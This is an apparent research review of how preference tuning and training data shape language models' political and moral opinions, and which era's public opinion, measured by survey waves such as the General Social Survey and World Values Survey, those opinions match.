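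A tendency to agree can make a model look centrist. Suppose "support" is the liberal answer to half of a survey's questions, and a model supports 70 percent of proposals regardless of their content. It gives the liberal answer to 70 percent of the questions in that half and 30 percent in the other, or 50 percent overall. If something similar happened in the election survey, tuning may have partly uncovered a lean that the base models already had. Asking each question again with the proposal reversed would help settle this, because a model that tends to agree would contradict itself.

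Some evidence suggests that models lean politically before tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three model families whose training corpora don't overlap. On eight policy issues, it found that the political skew of the training data correlated strongly with the positions of most of the base models, as well as those of the tuned ones. As in the Supreme Court study, however, correlations don't measure how far a model leans overall, so this finding is compatible with a large shift during tuning.

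### A starting model that already leaned liberal

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer report that a model gave the liberal position on 82 percent of political questions before they had trained it. This seems to contradict the view that base models are centrist.

The questions came from 124 Pew polls since 2019. The researchers reduced the answers to each question to two opposing options. They kept a question only if more than 65 percent of very liberal Democrats chose one option and more than 65 percent of very conservative Republicans chose the other. This left 719 political questions, and they held 374 of them out of training. The model's answer was the option with the higher probability, averaged over both orders of the options.

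The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict between the two studies, since Dierking and colleagues used only those that divide the two ends of the political spectrum. Scoring can't explain it, because both studies scored top answers. An average can give a different result from a count of top answers, as the Llama 70B figures show. A model that gives the liberal option 52 percent on every question looks centrist on average, but its top answer is liberal every time.

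The model with the 82 percent figure had probably already been through post-training. Dierking and colleagues use "base" for any model from which their own training starts, and one of their three is GPT-4.1 mini, a finished OpenAI model. They don't specify which model produced the 82 percent. The starting version of Llama 3.1 could take either side when told to on 88 percent of their main set of questions, and it could also explain its view in its own words. Base models are usually much worse at following such instructions. The figure also matches the roughly 82 percent implied by the variance of the finished models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested. The two studies used different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the starting model were already tuned, in which case the studies don't conflict.

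Dierking and colleagues chose the direction of the tuning, so their main experiment is useful whichever kind of model they started from. They used everyday dilemmas with two answers, each expressing a value such as individual choice or loyalty to the group. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. After three passes through the training questions, the Llama copies chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. The researchers call this "default collapse". It happened in both directions, even when the starting model had favoured the other side.

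On the Pew questions, the same training led models to side with the group they were trained on for 93 percent of political questions and 89 percent of religious ones. In a version with preference tuning, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions to imitate raters who disagree. At the strongest setting, the resulting models still sided with the majority on 93 percent of new questions.

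Tuning can move a model to either side of an issue, so it doesn't inherently make models liberal. This fits the different results for OpenAI and AI21 in 2023. Falcon, Llama and Qwen all move left, probably because their developers' tuning data or methods have something in common.

The experiment also suggests that if a tuned model fails to answer like someone from 1990 when asked, it may still have learned how people argued then. After training toward one side, Llama followed instructions to take either side on only 0.9 percent of multiple-choice questions, down from 88 percent. But when it had to answer in its own words, it still leaned toward the opposing side if told to. The researchers then trained it to recognise which answer expressed which value, without asking it to change its own answers. After that, it could take either side on 95 percent of questions when told to, while its unprompted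 answers mostly stayed where the earlier training had put them. GPT-4o-mini showed something similar with prose from the 1910s, which it imitated much better after a little extra training than after a prompt alone.

### Issues where opinion moved fast

No published comparison seems to give separate before-and-after results for same-sex marriage, marijuana or gender roles. The election survey mostly covers issues such as gun control and health care, on which the two parties have disagreed for decades, so a model that moves toward strong Democrats on them isn't moving toward the opinions of any particular year. Across the 43 finished models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, about half of the positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. The researchers note that only a minority of American voters hold such views. A model that holds them may not match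 the American public of any year.

There is slightly more evidence on religion, where the models seem to lean less to the left. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on religion. Dierking and colleagues found that their starting model split 52 to 48 between the positions of atheists and Protestants, on the same kind of test that gave 82 percent for politics. The religion split is based on only 50 questions, so each one moves it by two points. Still, the two results suggest that a tuned model could match the opinions of a recent public on one topic and an older one on another.

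Findings on other issues suggest two ways tuning might change answers to the same-sex item. If tuning only sharpened answers, a base model at 55 percent acceptance would move to near 99 percent and one at 45 percent to near 1 percent, both outside the range of every survey wave. If tuning also moved answers to the liberal side, both models would be near 99 percent. In that case, the tuned model's answer would show almost nothing about the era of the base model's opinions, and it would be too extreme to show which year's standards the tuning reflected.

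Newer models might also avoid the question. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models they tested rarely refused to answer, with rates as low as 1 to 2 percent. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models' political stances on politicians' social media posts, found that tuned models gave neutral responses far more often than their base versions. The rate rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. These rates may not carry over to survey questions. But if a model mainly declines to answer on contested subjects, a score based only on its remaining answers will leave out many of the issues most useful for dating its opinions.

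The largest gap in this research is that no study appears to have scored base and tuned versions of the same models against several survey waves from different years. Aldahoul and colleagues came closest by using the 2022 and 2024 election surveys, but they built a separate scale for each year and compared the models with party groups. They didn't test which year's public a model matched better, and two years would be too short a span to show much. OpinionQA draws on polls about different subjects, so a difference between two polls could reflect the subject as easily as the date. Dierking and colleagues pooled all 124 of their polls. A direct test could use existing waves of the General Social Survey and some of the many models whose base and tuned versions developers have released.

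## How preference tuning turns judgments into model opinions

When raters only slightly prefer one answer, preference tuning can make a model give that answer almost every time. This follows from the mathematics of the method, and it makes it hard to tell which era a tuned model's opinions come from.

### From comparisons to a reward

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the usual procedure in three steps:

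1. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number called its reward. They fit the rewards so that the gap between two answers predicts how often raters prefer one to the other.
3. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

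The formula for the second step is

share of raters preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal rewards correspond to an even split, and a split of 55 to 45 corresponds to a gap of about 0.2. The third step then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the old one, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Beta (β) is the weight of the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the new model closer to the old one and gives the rewards less influence.

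*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution that perfect training would reach:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. With only two answers, the odds of the first against the second are multiplied by exp(reward gap / β).

### How a mild majority becomes near-certainty

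Suppose a model starts at 50 percent acceptance on the same-sex item, and the reward for "not wrong at all" is higher than the reward for "wrong" by twice beta. The odds of acceptance rise from 1 to exp(2), or 7.4. Acceptance then rises to 7.4 / 8.4, or 88 percent, compared with a high of 62 percent in any wave of the General Social Survey.

Raters only have to split slightly unevenly to produce a gap of twice beta. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a 55 to 45 split produces that gap. The table shows where a model would end up with a beta of 0.1, assuming that each rater prefers the answer they agree with.

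| Acceptance before tuning | Raters split 50–50 | 52–48 | 55–45 | 62–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, like the public of 1990 | 13% | 25% | 53% | 95% |
| 42%, like the public of 2010 | 42% | 62% | 84% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 88% | 99% |

The last column uses the split of the American public in 2021. Even raters who represented that public perfectly would produce a model with at least 95 percent acceptance, which matches no public on record. Raters who represented the public of 1990 would take a model from 50 percent to almost zero. A model that starts at 50 percent would end up within the range of the survey waves only if between 45 and 51 percent of raters preferred the accepting answer.

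The tuned model's answer would show little more than which side most raters took. Public acceptance passed 50 percent around 2014, so a model that gives a strongly accepting answer on this item could have been tuned by raters whose opinions matched the public's in either 2016 or 2021.

Raising beta wouldn't simply make the model match its raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a case with two answers and a beta of 1, in which the tuned model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by the share of raters who prefer that answer, then rescaled. If the starting model gives an answer 13 percent and 62 percent of raters prefer it, the tuned model gives it 20 percent, which falls between the results of the 1990 and 2000 survey waves. An answer that starts at zero stays there, whatever the raters prefer. Removing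 the penalty instead makes the model put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

Developers have practical reasons to keep beta small. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a weaker penalty generally improved scores on a chat benchmark, up to a point. Exaggerating the majority's preference can also filter out raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 percent of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Random error is a good reason to side with the majority on which of two summaries is accurate, but not on whether something is morally wrong.

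They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps answers varied and one that keeps them close to the starting model. When the two parts are weighted correctly, the model reproduces the raters' split, apart from the starting model's influence. In their experiments, the best results came from settings between that weighting and standard tuning, because answer quality fell when they allowed too much variety.

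### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop well short of it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues reported a controlled test of how the opinions in tuning data affect the result of training.

The researchers used three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they took questions from OpinionQA on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 reworded versions, and the other half only for testing. They then built eleven training sets for each pair, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent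 in steps of 10.

They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B with three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. The mixture determines how many examples carry each group's answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each pair held both groups' answers, and the mixture determined how often each was the chosen one.
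- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to a question and becomes more likely to give those that score above the average of the eight. The researchers drew one group's answer as the target, with odds set by the mixture, and rewarded the answers that matched it. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Every model began with SFT. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. All stages before the last normally used a balanced mixture.

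Liu and colleagues scored each model by how often its top answer matched the first group, out of the questions on which it matched either group. When 60 percent of the examples carried the Democratic answer, Llama matched the Democratic answer on 72 percent of the covered questions after SFT and 75 percent after both SFT and DPO.

The table averages this exaggeration over the three models and three pairs of groups. Exaggeration is how many points further the model was from an even split than its training data was. The maximum is 25, for a model that turned every imbalance into a 100–0 split.

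| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training sequence. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. On uncovered questions, the models still moved toward the group with more examples, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data, so the average exaggeration is negative.

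Part of the exaggeration comes from counting only top answers, which hides how evenly a model's answers are split. When the researchers compared full distributions of answers, the effect shrank for all five sequences, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear.

A more serious problem is that the models had partly learned which option numbers to pick. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, training on a larger share of Democratic examples made a model look more Republican in most cases. Labeling the options with letters instead of numbers also weakened the effect. The experiment is good evidence that tuning exaggerates an imbalance when the test looks like the training data, but weaker evidence that the models acquired general political opinions. The apparent spread to questions the training data didn't cover is particularly doubtful, since a habit of choosing high or low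 numbers would carry over to any question in the same format.

### Reasoning and attempts to restore balance

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that write out their reasoning before answering, as many current models do, and the exaggeration on covered questions mostly disappeared. With 60 percent Democratic examples, such a model sided with Democrats on roughly 60 percent of questions, but it was almost certain of its answer to each one. It did not reproduce the disagreement people have about individual questions, so its answers would still be too extreme compared with a survey wave.

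The researchers also tried to undo the partisan lean in eleven versions of Llama that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version back to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they were, and moving a strongly Republican model to the middle with DPO took data with a clear Democratic majority. After SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, four of the eleven versions didn't reach an even split with any mixture of data.

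The formula predicts the DPO result. Balanced judgments imply a reward gap of zero, and because exp(0) is 1, the model doesn't change. If a base model has the opinions of 2010, raters who are evenly divided on an issue will leave its opinion on that issue unchanged, however recently they gave their judgments.

A model can also keep traces of an earlier opinion after tuning reverses it. The researchers halved the changes from the last training stage. This flipped 48 to 59 percent of answers back where a second stage had reversed the model's original lean, but at most 1 percent where it had left the lean in place. This suggests that a tuned model that gives modern answers may still hold much of what it learned before tuning.

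None of these mixtures varied the date of the opinions. The same design would work with the most common answers from 1990 and 2021 in place of Republicans' and Democrats' answers, and would show how much recent opinion a tuning set needs to outweigh the older opinions a model starts with.

### Tuning data with few opinions in them

Nearly all the training examples in the mixture experiment were opinions, but ordinary tuning data contain far fewer. Xu and colleagues found this when they searched OLMo's tuning datasets for the Supreme Court cases they were studying.

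Moderately diluting the opinions with other data doesn't remove their effect. Liu and colleagues mixed 2,500 opinion examples with up to 12,500 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still exaggerated the imbalance. Even in the most diluted mix, though, one example in six was an opinion, which is probably a much higher share than in most commercial tuning data.

Training on example answers can also change a model's stances, even when the examples weren't written to teach opinions. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two general-purpose datasets and asked them 550 open questions about issues such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older model that often declined to take sides.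 Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on the other dataset, Alpaca, which consists of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

A model can thus inherit its reluctance to answer from an earlier model's policy on sensitive subjects, which also dates from a particular time. For example, a developer who trains on WildChat in 2026 is teaching a new model how OpenAI wanted a chatbot to handle immigration several years earlier.

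Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning, using HH-RLHF and another standard dataset, UltraFeedback. They conclude that it changed the models' stances very little, because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same side and differ in length, tone and style. But in their own figures, tuning on UltraFeedback raised the supportive share on climate change by 20 points with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. For comparison, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 20 points between 2010 and 2021.

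Nearly all of that increase came from answers that had been neutral. One possible explanation is that the preferred answers were more direct, so the models learned to hedge less and showed a lean they already had. The data can't confirm this, but if it is right, a preference about tone can change a model's measured opinions without any rater judging an opinion.

To test what happens when the compared answers do disagree, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO on these pairs raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was chosen. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, probably because its penalty held the model near its starting point. The formula's extreme results are therefore possible, but depend on the method, the size of the penalty and whether the data contain real disagreement.

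Opinions can pass between models through training data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of tuned Llama models with opposite leans answer the same 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models leaned in the same directions as their teachers, but only slightly. The teachers were 63 points apart on average on covered questions, while the models trained on their answers were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart. This matters mainly because developers often train models on other models' answers, and such small shifts would be easy to miss.

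### Written rules and AI judges

Developers now use written rules and other models, as well as human raters, to judge answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of principles. OpenAI has published its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, since 2024. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets often contain machine-written answers scored by an existing reward model.

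Such judgments reflect more than one period. Anthropic's 2023 constitution took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, so a judge that applies it to the same-sex item has to rely on its own training to interpret it. The judgment may then combine a rule from 1948, an interpretation learned from text written in the 2010s, and tuning done in 2025.

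Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide evidence that a reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was adapted from, which is how developers usually build one. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "family". When the same developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data, the first scored versions of "Freedom" highest and the second versions of "Love".

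The difference was already present in the base models' word probabilities. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data for both families. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, though reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two.

These results show that a judge can keep preferences from its base model through a large amount of tuning. The values tested, such as "freedom" and "love", have no obvious era. If the same is true of moral questions on which opinion has changed, a judge trained mostly on text from the 2010s could reward that decade's opinions in a model built years later.

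AI judges could also make answers more extreme. Human raters disagree, which limits the reward gap. A judge that applies one rule consistently might prefer the same side in 95 percent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9, or 29 times a beta of 0.1. A model tuned on that reward would almost always give the preferred answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to treat contested political questions in a balanced way, which works against judges' opinions becoming the model's. But somebody still has to decide which questions are contested, and the answer depends on the period. A judge would have been right to treat same-sex relations as contested in 2010, and few people would now want a balanced answer on whether women should vote.

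A reward for neutrality could also leave older opinions in place. Suppose a model starts with 50 percent neutral answers, 21 percent accepting and 29 percent disapproving, and a judge raises the reward for neutral answers by four times beta while rewarding the other two equally. Neutral answers rise to 98 percent. The other answers keep their original proportions, so a researcher who leaves out the neutral ones will find that 42 percent of the rest are accepting, the same share as among the American public in 2010.

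## Which survey wave finished models match

In two studies, researchers asked finished models how a population would answer World Values Survey questions, and the models' estimates were on average closest to the newest survey wave. One study chose its countries in a way that may have favoured that wave. In the other, an older wave was often the closest for an individual country. This suggests a lag of several years, but errors unrelated to the age of a model's opinions could produce much of it.

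Both studies had models estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, because earlier research had found that such estimates match survey results better than token probabilities or repeated sampling. The results therefore show what the models have learned about the public, not which opinions they give as their own. A different method might match the models to a different era. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, notes that the option a tuned model rates most probable often isn't the one it picks when it answers in words.

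### Three waves and 75 questions

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, started from the 259 questions in wave 7, the newest. They removed questions that don't suit a model, such as those about facts or the respondent's past twelve months, which left 144. For the comparison over time, they used the 75 opinion questions shared by waves 5, 6 and 7. Including wave 4 would have cut the number to 48.

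The researchers showed each model five sample questions with arbitrary percentages to demonstrate the format, then asked it for percentages based on its "understanding of how humans may respond". The prompt didn't specify a country or year, so each model gave a single set of estimates. The researchers used the alignment score to compare these estimates with the results from each country and wave.

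GPT-5, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both scored highest against wave 7. Liu, Kaneko and Chu conclude that models match contemporary opinion best and guess that present-day raters are one reason.

That conclusion rests on a few countries per model, because the researchers kept only those that a model already matched about as well as an average of all countries did. They kept country c if

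|score of the model with c − score of the average public with c| < 0.02

For example, if the average public scored 0.88 with a country, a model had to score between 0.86 and 0.90 to pass. GPT-5 passed for Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. DeepSeek-R1 passed for Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. Three of the eight models in the study passed for fewer than five countries, so the researchers left them out of the comparison over time.

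### A filter based on the newest wave

According to the appendix, the researchers calculated the filter from wave 7, and they report no check with another wave. Choosing countries by their wave 7 scores can raise the wave 7 average even if the model matches every wave equally well. Models fell short of the average public's score in most countries, so the countries that passed were mostly those where the model did unusually well in wave 7. Some of that success will have been due to chance, which shouldn't raise the scores for waves 5 and 6 as much.

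An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model's true score is 0.86 for every country in every wave, but each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. About ten of 66 countries would score above 0.88 in wave 7. Those ten would average 0.89 in wave 7 but 0.86 in waves 5 and 6, so the model would appear to match recent opinion best.

The real effect is probably smaller. The questions are the same in every wave and a country's opinions change slowly, so a model that does unusually well with Japan in wave 7 probably does well with Japan in wave 6 too. But this kind of score also differs little between waves, so even a modest bias matters. Scores also varied less in wave 7 than in the earlier waves, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu interpret as better coverage of recent opinion. The filter could also have caused this, since it admits only countries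 whose wave 7 scores fall within a narrow band. Choosing the countries by their wave 5 scores, or using every country that took part in all three waves, would show whether the result holds without the advantage the filter gives wave 7.

### Forty countries on a map of values

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) avoided this problem by selecting countries only on how often the survey had covered them. A country had to be in wave 7 and at least two of waves 4 to 6. Forty countries qualified, 26 with three waves and 14 with four, and the interviews ran from about 1999 to 2023. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus.

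The study used ten questions that political scientists commonly combine to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize tolerance and participation. It draws on questions about happiness, trust, signing petitions, national priorities and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

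The researchers turned the answers to each question into a standardised score:

score = (average answer − average of all respondents in the survey) / standard deviation

They reversed the sign where necessary, so that higher scores always meant more secular or more self-expressive answers, and averaged the scores for each axis. On the ten-point homosexuality question, the average answer was 3.58 and the standard deviation was 3.21, so a country or model with an average of 5.19 scores 0.5. Since the self-expression axis has five questions, this score alone would move the country or model 0.1 up the axis.

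A typical prompt asked the model to "consider adults living in Argentina" and give the probability of each answer. The researchers repeated every question ten times and averaged the results. They also ran versions of the prompt that named both the country and the year of a survey, and one that named neither.

Naming the country brought the models' estimates much closer to that country's newest results, reducing the average distance from 0.49–0.62 units to 0.15–0.24. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The average error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

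### The implicit anchor

To find a model's implicit anchor for a country, Daryani and colleagues took the estimate from the prompt without a year and measured its distance from the country's position in each wave. If the model is at (x, y) and the country was at (x_w, y_w) in wave w, the distance is

√((x − x_w)² + (y − y_w)²)

The anchor is the survey wave with the smallest distance from the model's answers. The analysis covers 36 countries. It excludes Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus because opinions there hardly changed between waves, which makes the waves too similar to show which one a model matches.

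On average, every model was closest to the newest wave.

| Model | Distance from newest wave | From the wave before | From two waves before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.155 | 0.186 | 0.226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.227 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.316 |

But when the researchers matched each country to its own closest wave, many of those waves were older. The table gives the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the lags.

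| Model | Countries closest to the newest wave | Average lag in waves | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 36 (36%) | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.25) | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 0.89 (0.61 to 1.19) | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 21 of 36 (58%) | 0.69 (0.39 to 1.03) | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20 of 36 (56%) | 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94) | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) |

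The two tables are compatible. Countries whose opinions changed a lot dominate the averages, because a model near their newest position is much further from the older ones. The second table gives equal weight to countries whose opinions changed only a little, where all the waves are about equally far from the model's estimate and a small error determines which is closest.

### How much lag errors alone would produce

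All four confidence intervals for the lag exclude zero, but this is weak evidence that the models lag. The lag can't be negative, because no wave is later than the newest, so a single country with an older anchor makes the average positive. A model that reproduces current opinion well but with some errors will therefore appear to lag. An error toward older opinion may give a country an older anchor, while an error beyond the newest wave leaves the anchor at that wave and so doesn't offset the lag recorded in other countries.

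One useful comparison is with anchors picked at random. Daryani and colleagues don't make it, but it requires only their list of waves. With three waves, random picks give an average lag of one wave and choose the newest a third of the time. With four, the lag is 1.5 waves and the share a quarter. All four excluded countries had three waves, so 22 of the remaining 36 had three and 14 had four:

average lag = (22 × 1 + 14 × 1.5) / 36 = 1.19 waves

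share in the newest wave = (22 / 3 + 14 / 4) / 36 = 30%

For all 40 countries, the figures would be 1.18 waves and again 30 percent. Random picks would lag by a little over eight years.

Gemini and Qwen do clearly better than random picks, but Claude and GPT-5.5 do not do much better. Random picks would choose the newest wave for 13 or more of the 36 countries about a quarter of the time, and for 15 or more about a tenth of the time. Claude's confidence interval for the lag in waves includes 1.19, and GPT-5.5's ends at that value. For these two models, the anchors alone are weak evidence that the estimates belong to any particular period.

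A second calculation estimates how far a fully up-to-date model would appear to lag because of random error alone. Suppose a country moves 0.10 units in a straight line between successive waves, and a model's position is centered on the newest wave, with a normally distributed error along that line that has a standard deviation of 0.15. With similar errors perpendicular to the line, the average distance from the newest wave would be about 0.19, which is typical of the models in the study. The newest wave would then be the closest for 63 percent of countries. With the study's mix of three-wave and four-wave countries, the average apparent lag would be 0.55 waves.

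Gemini's and Qwen's results aren't far from these, and their confidence intervals include 0.55, so errors could explain most of their apparent lag of four to five years. The exact figure depends on the assumed size of the steps and errors, so this shows only that the lag could be small.

Errors alone explain Claude's result less well. In this example, the newest wave would be the closest for at least half the countries however large the errors were, because the errors would put half of them beyond it. If the true share were exactly half, a count of 13 or fewer out of 36, like Claude's, would happen about 7 percent of the time, and a count of 15 or fewer, like GPT-5.5's, about 20 percent. The average distances also suggest that Claude is somewhat behind. It is almost equally far from the two newest waves, as a model about halfway between them would be. Those waves are typically seven or eight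 years apart, so such a model would lag by three or four years, about half the seven that the anchors suggest.

Even that lag may not come from old text. Claude placed countries too close together on the axis from traditional to secular values, with only 65 percent of the spread in the survey. If this narrowing makes a secular country look less secular than it is, and the country has been growing more secular, the estimate will resemble the country's past even if the model was trained entirely on recent text.

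### Answers beyond the newest wave

Errors can also make a model look more up to date than it is. If public opinion has been moving in one direction and a model's answer is further in that direction than the public's in any wave, the newest wave will be the closest match, even if the gap is large.

A hypothetical model answers "not wrong at all" to the question about same-sex relations 95 percent of the time. With the answers merged into two options, its alignment score is 0.18 against the American public of 1990, 0.34 against 2000, 0.47 against 2010, 0.62 against 2018 and 0.67 against 2021. The model matches 2021 best, but it is still 33 points from that year's public, which is as far as that public was from the public of 2000. If the General Social Survey had ended in 1990, the model would have matched 1990 best, so the steady rise in its score is not strong evidence that its opinions are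 contemporary.

The 2024 wave changes the result in a misleading way. Acceptance fell to about 55 percent that year, so the model scores 0.60 against 2024 and its anchor stays at 2021. A researcher would record a three-year lag, even though the model's answer is further from public opinion in either year than the 2021 and 2024 results are from each other.

Preference tuning can push a model's own answers well past the public's, and its estimates of other people's answers may shift in the same direction. This could affect both World Values Survey studies. If GPT-5's estimates were more liberal than the survey answers from any wave in countries that were becoming more liberal, Liu, Kaneko and Chu would have found the same rise in scores toward wave 7. The alignment score can't rule this out because it doesn't show whether the estimates were more or less liberal than the survey answers.

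Daryani and colleagues do report the direction of the models' errors, and their results for Qwen fit this pattern. Most countries in the sample moved toward secular and self-expressive values, and Qwen's estimates were further along both axes than the countries' newest survey results, by 0.067 and 0.118 on average. Qwen was the least accurate of the four models, yet its anchor was the newest wave more often than any other model's. Gemini's anchor was the newest wave almost as often, but Gemini was the most accurate model and had no bias on the self-expression axis. Its anchors are therefore better evidence of up-to-date estimates than Qwen's.

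An overshoot can be accurate, because the newest wave may be several years old. The newest American results in the study are from 2017. If opinion kept moving in the same direction after that, a model that matched American opinion in 2026 exactly would be beyond the newest wave. Researchers can't use the survey to distinguish this model from one that exaggerates the trend.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gives an example of this ambiguity, though for behaviour rather than opinion. It compared models' answers for simulated South Koreans with a national survey of media use. Gemini's estimate of the share of people who used AI was 26 points above the 2024 result but only 7 points above the 2025 result. Its training data ended in January 2025, before the 2025 interviews, so it can't have learned that year's result from the survey. It may have learned about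 a trend that the 2024 survey was too early to show in full, or it may have overestimated AI use by an amount that real growth happened to match.

The study's other results make it harder to read this as foresight. Gemini's estimate for short videos was 40 points below the 2024 figure and 58 below the 2025 figure. Its average error across all questions was nearly the same for both years, at 17.0 points for 2024 and 17.5 for 2025. A researcher would date the model to 2025 from its AI use estimate alone, but to 2024 or earlier from its short video estimate alone.

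A signed measure would avoid much of the trouble at both ends of a survey series. A researcher could fit a line through the waves and find where the model falls on it, including positions after the last wave, instead of picking the nearest wave. Errors in the two directions could then cancel out. On the same-sex item, extending the trend of 1.6 points a year would place the model, at 95 percent, in about 2042. A researcher who saw a date that far outside the survey would at least know that the answer matches no public on record.

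### When the prompt names a year

If a model represented each period's public opinion accurately, giving it a year should move its estimates to that year's survey results. Daryani and colleagues first tested this with the year of the newest survey. Adding the year changed the average distance between the estimates and the newest results by less than 0.01 units for every model, compared with naming only the country. GPT-5.5 improved slightly in one statistical test, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers accounted for the choice of countries.

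The researchers conclude that adding a recent year to a question doesn't correct a model's lag. But if errors cause most of the lag, the date may have little to correct. They also point out that a question without a date already suggests the present, so adding a recent year shouldn't change much.

The models have more trouble with earlier years. Opinion in ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, moved fairly steadily in one direction. When the prompts named the year of each survey, the models' estimates for these countries moved in broadly the right direction but not far enough. The median estimated change between the first and last waves was 45 percent of the real change for Claude, 56 percent for Gemini, 58 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68 percent for Qwen. Since the models are fairly accurate for the newest wave, much of the shortfall probably comes from estimating past opinions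 as too similar to present ones.

The models also overestimated change in the four countries where opinion hardly moved. The median shift in these countries was 0.10 units in the survey and 0.11 to 0.17 in the models' estimates. With only four countries, this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with models partly applying a general pattern of modernisation instead of each country's own history.

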